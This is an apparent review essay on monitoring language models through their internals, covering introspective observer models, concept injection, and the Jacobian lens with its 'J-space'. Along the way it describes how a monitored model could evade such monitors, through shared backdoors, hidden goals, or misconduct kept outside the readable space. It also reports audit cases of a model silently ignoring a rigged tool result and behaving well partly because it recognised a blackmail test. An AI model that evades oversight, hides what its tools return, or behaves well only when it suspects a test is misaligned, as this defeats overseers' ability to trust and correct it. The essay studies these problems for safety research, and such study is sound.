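These scores come from the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers without reasoning. When the observer reasoned before writing down a probability, reinforcement learning raised its score from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822. An appendix gives 0.907 for supervised training alone, so the best result doesn't seem to depend on the second stage.

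Some of the gaps are sensitive to individual cases. The reward-hacking test has 20 positive and 20 negative cases, which make 400 positive-negative pairs. Each case belongs to 20 of those pairs, so a single badly scored transcript can lower the test's AUROC by 0.05.

The observer's lead over honesty training also depends on one test, value leakage. When given a special prompt to be honest, the honesty-trained assistant scored 0.884 overall. It scored 0.767 on value leakage, compared with the observer's 0.890, but both averaged about 0.91 on the other four tests. The researchers left this prompt out of their main comparison because they had not tuned prompts for the other methods.

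### Reading the computation or predicting the behaviour

Inkling-Small and Nemotron scored low, although both are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and were trained on the same data. They do not share its weights, so the researchers infer that access to the assistant's internals helps.

This control is weaker than it looks, because both models also did much worse than GLM-5.3, which had no such training. On false claims to be human or to have run code, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 from the text alone, while the two trained models scored between 0.52 and 0.63. Evidently the text contained enough information, and the training had not made these models competent at using it. Their scores may therefore show a failure of training more than a lack of access. (The appendix also gives Inkling-Small's score as 0.646 to 0.663, not 0.684.)

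The observer's training didn't require it to read the assistant's earlier computation either. In the prediction task, the assistant had not yet responded. In the hidden-trait task, the researchers deleted the instruction before the observer processed the conversation, so the activations it could read were not the ones that had produced the response. In the main test, the retrained model processed transcripts that the original model had written. Its score was almost as high, at 0.899, on transcripts from the retrained assistant.

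An observer can also succeed by using the dispositions it shares with the assistant. Suppose the assistant agrees with a user that someone behaved badly. The observer might read the earlier computation and find that the user's opinion influenced the verdict. Or it could judge the story itself without the opinion and find that its verdict differs from the assistant's. The sycophancy test can't distinguish these methods, since its labels record how the assistant usually responds with and without the opinion.

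Ordinary transcripts can't separate them, because the same weights and the same text always give the same activations, apart from rounding. An experimenter has to break that link:

| Control | If the observer reads the computation | If it relies on shared dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stored activations behind the assistant's answer, but not the text | Its answers should change to match | Its answers should stay the same |
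| Train a different model to imitate the assistant, then train that model as an observer | The imitator should do worse | The imitator should do about as well |
| Give the trained observer the transcript as quoted text in a new conversation | It should do worse | It should do about as well |

The last control is the weakest, because the model may recompute much of the same information from the quotation. The researchers tried something close to it with the retrained model in its assistant role. On sycophancy, the model scored 0.838 when shown its transcripts as quoted text and 0.902 when asked in the original conversation. The gap is consistent with the model reading some of its earlier computation, but the wording of the question also differed. Evidence from imitation is mixed. Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on that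 behaviour did. But Song and colleagues found, in a study of judgments about language, that similarity between models explained most of a model's advantage in predicting itself.

### Training a model to explain itself

The observer is trained on answers that describe behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead used answers from experiments on a model's internals. They tested whether a model trained to explain its own computations explains them more accurately than a different model with the same training.

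In one task, the explainer predicted the effect of replacing an activation. The target network processed "Paris is the capital of", and the experimenter replaced one of its activations with one from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the replacement activation and predicted whether the target's answer would change, and to what. In another task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicted what would happen without the hint. The target in both tasks was Qwen3-8B. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

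| Explainer | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made most of the difference, but the model also had a clear advantage in explaining itself. That advantage was larger for the hint task, in which the explainer receives only text. A copy of Qwen can work out its own answer without the hint, and that answer will often match the target's. Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. Shared dispositions could therefore explain this result at least as well as access to the target's computation.

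A third task shows that the advantage extends to models closely related to the target. The explainer received a direction from inside Llama 3.1 8B and had to describe the text that activates it. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77.0, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. On complete activations, which were not part of the training, the two Llamas scored 49.7 and 49.3 and Qwen scored 21.1. The larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 12.6, or 33.8 after the researchers had first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that similar activations matter more than size.

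A trained self-explainer could also keep describing the model as it was before training changed it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B by regenerating the training answers at every step so that a fixed share agreed with the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% agreed, the explanations matched the current model better than they matched the original. At 60% or less, they matched neither well. It isn't known whether the observer has a similar threshold, but the drift in its assistant is a reason to check.

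### Whether a report and a decision share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a physical sign that a self-report depends on what it describes. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. For example, five hidden random numbers might determine how Gregor Samsa weighs a washing machine's noise, price and other attributes. In a separate conversation, the model had to state the numbers. It couldn't infer them from common sense, and this training included no such reports.

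The model learned to follow the intended preferences closely well before it learned to report accurately how it was choosing. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair for one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. Identical patterns would score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average score was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

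The researchers checked the estimates by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and running the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full effect, which is good evidence that their reports and choices had a common cause. Both drew on preferences stored in the weights. Each report and each decision took place in its own conversation, so the reports didn't come from reading the decisions.

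A supervisor could use this test without understanding the report, which would help with claims that nobody can check from outside. So far the test can distinguish groups of models but not individual models, because the scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues consider high similarity good evidence that a report is accurate, but low similarity only weak evidence that it is inaccurate.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

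Concept injection comes closest to the control that changes activations while the text stays the same. Lindsey tested it on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). To find a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's activation for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, added the vector to its residual stream, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

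A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. The injected vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In one failure, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

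Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to what a supervisor would check. When he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer, the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected a representation of "bread" into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, but someone who could change those activations could falsify the account.

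Larger replications separate detection from naming. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models. These are the highest rates for any layer, counting only coherent responses:

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

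When Qwen named the wrong concept, it was "apple" 75% of the time, whichever concept the researchers had injected. They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it.

Even the detection rates may be inflated by false agreement. At many layers, the models were as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. At a setting where this didn't happen, Qwen still claimed in 29% of cases to feel as though it had hands. Its detection rate was higher, so false agreement doesn't explain the whole effect.

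*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detecting an injected vector and naming it to largely separate parts of Gemma 3 27B. In detection, some features respond to many kinds of injected vector and suppress other features that normally produce the answer "no". Naming depends mostly on later layers. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, its output reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In another model, Olmo, real detection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse responses.

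That training may also hide the ability. When the researchers removed Gemma's refusal direction, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. A supervisor that relies on the model's ordinary answers may therefore underestimate what the model can detect.

In most of these experiments the injection continued while the model answered, so the model may have been responding to its present state. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by injecting a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a first exchange with fixed text, and stopping before they asked about it. The only trace of the injection was then in the stored results of the earlier computation.

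At first, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. This is the best evidence here that a model can use its earlier computation to answer a question about itself, but it is fragile. Injection also moved answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The document helped a larger Qwen model too, but made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

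None of these experiments tested the observer. Its developers say that directly manipulating internal states is one way to test whether the observer can report anything that the assistant's outputs don't reveal. One could alter the stored activations behind an assistant's answer, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the observer's account changes correctly.

### Access against independence

Sharing a network gives the supervisor more information but makes it less independent. If training has taught the model a false medical claim, the assistant will repeat it and the observer may find nothing wrong. A backdoor triggered by the year 2024 could affect both roles, because both process the text containing the year. A model that has learned to conceal a goal as the assistant might also conceal it as the observer. The researchers who studied the observer consider such spillover plausible but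 did not test models with hidden goals.

One reply is to give the observer and the assistant separate objectives. Training rewards the observer only for accuracy, so making the assistant look good earns it no extra reward. The separate observer did better than the assistant trained to report on itself, which is modest evidence for this approach. But the reward covers only answers that can be checked against the assistant's behaviour. If a hidden goal never shows in the sampled responses, the training can't correct an observer that fails to report it.

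The observer and the assistant also share weights, even though their objectives are separate. Training the observer raised the assistant's own score under direct questioning from 0.776 to 0.892. That side effect was welcome, but training the assistant could also affect the observer. The researchers therefore advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, since this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

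Engineers could separate the observer from the assistant further by switching on the observer's added weights only while it is answering. This would leave the assistant unchanged, although both roles would still depend on the same original weights. Engineers could also use a close relative of the target as the observer. Llama 3's success in describing Llama 3.1 suggests that an earlier version might read a model nearly as well without sharing flaws that later training introduced, though it would still share flaws from before the two versions split.

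The most common reply is to use the observer alongside monitors that don't share its weights. Li, Guo and colleagues hold that self-explanations always need checking against experiments on the model when the stakes are high. The observer's tests suggest that it and the outside monitor have different strengths. The outside monitor was almost perfect on false claims to be human or to have run code, while the observer's largest gains were on sycophancy and value leakage, where the text contains less evidence.

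How much it helps to combine the observer with an outside monitor depends on whether the two miss the same cases. Suppose the observer misses 100 of 1,000 dishonest transcripts and the outside monitor misses 200. If their errors are independent, both miss only about 20. If the outside monitor misses every transcript that the observer misses, the combination still misses 100. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends such combinations but doesn't report how often the two miss the same cases.

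## Whether inspection needs separate modules

Probes, activation oracles and the observer all work without a map of the network's parts. Yet a plausible argument holds that a supervisor without such a map can't inspect a subnetwork at all:

1. To inspect a subnetwork, a supervisor must know which activity belongs to it.
2. An ordinary trained network has no fixed boundaries between its subnetworks.
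3. So a supervisor can't inspect the subnetworks of an ordinary trained network.

### The missing premise

The conclusion follows only if a fixed boundary is the only way to learn which activity belongs to a subnetwork. This premise is unstated and probably false. Without a boundary in the architecture to guide them, Han and colleagues used attribution patching and ablation to find neurons for formal reasoning, and Saha and colleagues trained maps that separated two tasks into different subspaces.

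A defender of the argument can answer that such boundaries are partly the investigator's choice. For example, the separation that Han and colleagues found faded as they counted more neurons. This is a fair point about the edges, but a module can still exist without exact edges. A supervisor's knowledge of an emergent module is approximate, and how much that matters depends on what the supervisor uses that knowledge for.

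Ordinary networks do have some fixed boundaries. Designers set the boundaries between layers, attention heads, MLPs and token positions, and a supervisor can copy the exact output of any of these. But these boundaries don't match divisions between functions. The boundaries between experts in a mixture of experts generally don't either, since one expert can handle both spices and preprocessor directives. So if "subnetwork" means a part with a particular function, the designer's boundaries don't reliably provide the knowledge that the first premise requires.

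Whether a supervisor needs that knowledge at all depends on what it is trying to find out.

### Three questions about one reading

Suppose the direction for "about France" is (0.8, 0.6), as before, and two parts of a network write to the same residual stream. Part A writes (1.2, 0.9) and part B writes (0.4, 0.3), so the stream holds their sum, (1.6, 1.2). A supervisor could check three things about the stream.

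| Question | What the supervisor does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the stream represent? | Reads the sum along the France direction | France, at strength 2.0 |
| Which part produced it? | Reads each part's contribution before the layer adds it | A wrote 1.5 and B wrote 0.5 |
| Did anything other than A contribute? | Compares A's contribution with the total | Yes, 0.5 came from elsewhere |

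A supervisor can find out what the stream represents without the network being divided into separate modules. The reading would be 2.0 whether A had written all of it or forty parts had written 0.05 each. Knowing what the stream represents is often enough for an alarm that has to go off whenever a model represents a plan to deceive.

To find out which part of a network produced a signal, a supervisor needs a boundary around each candidate. The boundary can be drawn after training, and it can enclose more than one function. An attention head, a layer or a list of neurons will do. The part the supervisor identifies may only have copied something that another part wrote in an earlier layer, in which case the supervisor has to trace the signal further back.

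Ruling out other contributions is the hardest, because it requires accounting for everything outside the part. In the example, subtraction is enough because the contributions add up. But suppose a later neuron responds only when the France reading exceeds 1.8. Neither A's 1.5 nor B's 0.5 would activate it alone. Removing either one silences the neuron, so an investigator who ablates one part at a time would give each full credit for activating it. This problem can arise whether or not A and B are fixed modules, since modules with clear boundaries can combine in the same way.

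The first premise is therefore true when the supervisor's task is to trace a signal to its source or exclude other sources, but false when the task is to identify what the network represents. Even where the premise is true, an investigator can draw the boundary between modules after training.

### Reading what the parts write

The most serious objection to the argument that inspection needs separate modules is that a supervisor can instead read the stream the modules share. In a transformer, anything one layer passes to a later one must go through the residual stream. Although the steps inside an MLP don't appear there, its output does.

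*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces a method for this called the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. It turns an activation into a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

A *Jacobian* is a table of gradients. Here it gives the amount by which each number in the model's final vector would change if someone slightly changed each number in an earlier vector. The researchers computed it for 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and took the average:

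J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all passages and all positions t′ ≥ t

In this formula, h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. Each layer has its own J. To read an activation h, the lens applies J and then the steps that the model itself uses to score tokens:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

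W is the fixed matrix that converts a final vector into token scores, and norm rescales the vector first.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers, (a, b). In one passage the final vector responds to them as (a + 2b, a), and in another as (0, a). The average response is (0.5a + b, a), so an activation of (1, 2) becomes (2.5, 1). If the first number is the score for "France" and the second is the score for "cooking", "France" scores higher. An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out J and scores the activation (1, 2) as if it were already the final vector, which would put "cooking" first.

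The averaging separates an activation's general tendency from what it does in one passage. It also reduces computation, because J has to be calculated only once per layer. That calculation requires gradients, and so access to the weights, but afterwards a supervisor needs only the activations and the finished matrices. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labelled examples, and it uses no second language model that could confabulate.

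One of the tests used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activation alone. This changed the answer from 8 to 6, and they did not have to find the part of the network that identifies animals to do it. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

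### A small readable set

Each token has its own J-lens direction. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the activations that combine positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25. These directions use the same neurons as the rest of the network, so the J-space is not a separate module.

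Most of a typical activation lies outside the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. But this small share has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. The researchers split vectors for whole concepts into a J-space component, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, while they swapped in either the J-space component or the remainder of a different item. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders, scaled to the same size.

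**Broadcast.** The researchers tested whether many different computations use the same direction. They swapped one country's direction for another's in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and did the same for months, animals and number words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the answer to all four questions about the country. In the full paper, 42 of 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Over all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Countries thus fit the idea of a shared direction well, while small numbers either bypass the J-space or have a format that the lens doesn't capture.

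The weights provide separate evidence. In the middle layers, MLPs responded up to about ten times as strongly to a J-lens direction as to a random one. A few attention heads also seem to specialise in copying J-space content between positions. When the researchers switched off the 1% of heads that did this best, the model's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Its next-token choice in ordinary text changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads.

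About 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, but many of them belong to one idea. After the model read only the word "shark", its top words also included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the researchers gave it lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer. A supervisor therefore gets something closer to the current topic than to a record of everything the model has read.

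To find out what the J-space is for, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, over a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, since removing those would have interfered with the answer. With the widest band, accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but barely fell on classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting facts from a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. The researchers interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

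A more targeted experiment used eight passages, one of them in Spanish. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name the wrong language. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens's output included the word "Spanish" in every case, so the word's presence didn't show which tasks depended on it.

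A supervisor can also use the lens to test its suspicions. In a scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed a set of directions for words about tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined in the other 167, so its good behaviour depended only partly on recognising the test. The experiment identified one cause of the model's decision without locating a module that recognises tests.

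### What the lens leaves out

A defender of modularity can reply that the J-space is a small readable part of a model's processing, and that much of the rest is unreadable. The J-space's share of variance doesn't prove this by itself, since the swaps showed that a small signal can matter more than a large one. Better evidence comes from how a model decides where to end a line. To continue a passage with regular line breaks, the model had to track the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens's output. When the researchers asked it for the count, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The same kind of swap during the ordinary continuation didn't move the line break.

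The J-space and the rest of the activation can represent the same text differently. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the lens's ranking, but the output of a probe for Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed, barely changed. Real Python code changed that output strongly. A supervisor that used only the lens could mistake the language the model was imagining for the language it had identified.

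These gaps matter for safety because a model might handle misconduct as it handles line breaks, through an automatic routine that never enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that enough training could make a harmful behaviour automatic in this way, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient.

The lens also leaves a gap in roughly the first third of the network, where its output is mostly noise. These layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that an average over many passages can't decode. A measurement that doesn't use the lens suggests that there is a real transition in the middle of the network. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors. Early activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network they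 settled sharply on one country or the other. This result doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing readable.

The lens is also limited to single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so the lens lists only "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". The researchers tried a variant that covers about 12,700 common words, including long ones. It worked about equally well for words of any length, but someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and the variant sometimes listed the final answer before the intermediate steps. A larger vocabulary would still not show how the words fit together, such as who is deceiving whom when the list contains "user", "deceive" and "assistant".

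These are serious limits on what a supervisor can decode, but few come from missing boundaries between modules. If a designer had enclosed the first third of the network in a labelled module, the lens's output there would be just as noisy. A boundary would help identify which component put "spider" into the stream, which the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues say that how content gets into the J-space remains unexplained. They also found no evidence that the processing outside it consists of separate modules, so the lens works even though nobody has established that such modules exist.

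### A calculator that returned the wrong number

In one case, the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 needed more than a list of represented concepts. Testers gave the model an arithmetic question whose correct answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

The transcript fits several explanations. The model might have noticed the error and redone the sum, miscopied the tool's result, or worked out the answer before the tool replied and then ignored the reply. A user would get the right number in each case, but the last explanation is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the model to report what its tools return.

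Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to describe the model's activations, and the descriptions suggested that the model had an answer ready in advance. To check whether the reported number came from this precomputed answer, they used an *attribution graph*, which traced the number back to it.

An attribution graph is a diagram of what influenced one output for one input. Its nodes are features of the kind that sparse autoencoders find. Each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to a later feature or to the output, calculated as the first feature's activity multiplied by a gradient. The example below uses invented numbers for the arrows into the final answer. Positive contributions favour 491 and negative ones favour 492.

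| Source | Activity | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer computed before the tool replied | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Number returned by the tool | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Activity that the features don't capture | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.2 |

The total favours 491. Without the precomputed answer, the total would be −0.8 and the model would output 492. An engineer can check this prediction from the graph by ablating the precomputed-answer feature.

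The graph needs boundaries of a kind, since it assigns each contribution to a named source. But those sources are features found after training, and one function may involve many of them in several layers. The unexplained activity in the last row limits what the graph can rule out. Its contribution of 0.4 was too small to have changed the answer, but if it had been 4.0, it would have been the largest influence and the supervisor couldn't have identified it. The graph also covers only this input, so it doesn't show whether the model would ignore the tool on another question.

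In an audit scenario where Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong output, the J-lens listed "hiding" as the model called the tool and "secret" just after the result arrived. "Hiding" appeared before there was any wrong result to hide, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private. A supervisor that knew only what the activations represented could have wrongly concluded that the model was planning to deceive.

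They also gave the lens to an automated auditor and tested the auditor on claims about six transcripts. It did about as well as an auditor that used a natural language autoencoder on four of them, including the one with the calculator. It did worse on a model that answered English prompts in Russian, because the lens's output contained no Russian-related words at the early positions where the autoencoder's descriptions did. The right answers came largely from the autoencoder study, so the comparison measures agreement with that method as well as accuracy.

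### How far the comparison with the brain holds

The argument from modularity is appealing partly because many neuroscientists describe the brain as a set of specialised systems. Gurnee and colleagues took the word "workspace" from *global workspace theory*. In this theory, specialised processors work largely in isolation, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared channel that broadcasts it to all of them.

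Two neuroscientists who helped to develop the theory assess the comparison. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, find close parallels in the J-space's selectivity, its wide connections and its use in flexible reasoning. They call the finding a landmark for research on consciousness. Anthropic had invited outside commentary, and the two discussed drafts with one of the paper's researchers, so theirs is an informed opinion but not an entirely detached one. (Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.)

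Dehaene and Naccache's largest reservations concern anatomy. The theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons, with long connections and a higher density in certain regions, but the J-space has no neurons of its own. They think that physical constraints probably favoured specialised cells in the brain, and that this matters little for whether a machine can do the same job. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. They accept that successive layers, and the model's own text fed back as input, may partly compensate for the lack of loops.

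They were also unsure about *ignition*, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. The experiment with blended countries came after their first draft, and they accept it as evidence of a similar transition. They thought the J-space's 25 or so active directions were far too many compared with the three or four items in human working memory, until further tests showed that those directions represent only a few separate ideas. Holding a concept in mind while doing arithmetic also interfered moderately with the arithmetic. The computed answer reached the top of the lens's ranking in 72% of trials instead of 95%.

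Dehaene and Naccache write that a distinction between closed modules and a workspace appears with training. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrate the workspace but say explicitly that they have no evidence for the modules. According to the theory, the brain's workspace exists to connect processors that would otherwise be isolated. Something like that workspace can be read in Claude, although nobody has found isolated processors there.

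The commentary also led to an experiment in which the boundaries between layers matter. The model read a sentence that implied a country, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the implied country's direction in the later middle layers made the model less likely to say it under both instructions. Removing it in the earlier middle layers didn't affect the model's ability to name the country when asked, but when told to name a different one, it named the implied country about five times as often. The same word therefore had different roles at different depths, so a supervisor has to know which layer a reading comes from to interpret it, and the architecture already separates the layers.

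### A fixed boundary that supplies no meaning

If missing boundaries were the main obstacle to inspection, a supervisor clearly separated from its target should be able to read the target's internal processing easily. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a possible counterexample in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of essays on how the brain might work and what that would imply for AI.

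Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, such as those for hunger, pain and fear. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts without knowledge of the world and acquires it during life. On this account the division is anatomical and exists before learning, so the subsystems resemble fixed modules more than emergent ones.

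The steering subsystem needs information about what the learning subsystem is doing. For example, it should prepare the body for food when a person thinks of the cake in the kitchen. But the genome can't list the cortical neurons that will represent cake, because they depend on what each person learns. So the steering subsystem can receive signals from the cortex and still have no way to interpret them.

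Byrnes proposes that trained predictors, which he calls *thought assessors*, solve this problem. One of them might work like this:

1. It receives activity from the cortex and predicts whether the body will soon need saliva.
2. The person eats, or doesn't, and the steering subsystem registers the outcome through its own circuits.
3. The difference between the prediction and the outcome adjusts the predictor's connections.
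4. After enough meals, the thought of cake in the kitchen produces a strong prediction, and the steering subsystem starts salivation before any food arrives.

This is close to how a developer trains a probe, except that later events replace human labels, and it has similar limits. The steering subsystem gets the equivalent of "food soon" rather than "cake in the kitchen", and several different thoughts could produce the same signal. A predictor can also learn to respond to something that merely accompanies food, such as the sound of a particular cupboard. The predictor can learn only what the steering subsystem can check afterwards, which leaves out most of what a person thinks about.

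Byrnes's account is a hypothesis about the brain, and these predictors may not exist in the form he describes. If he is right, even a supervisor with a permanent anatomical boundary and direct connections to its target has to learn what the signals mean. A developer who trains a probe on an ordinary transformer has the same task. There is no such boundary in that case, but the developer can choose the probe's training examples.
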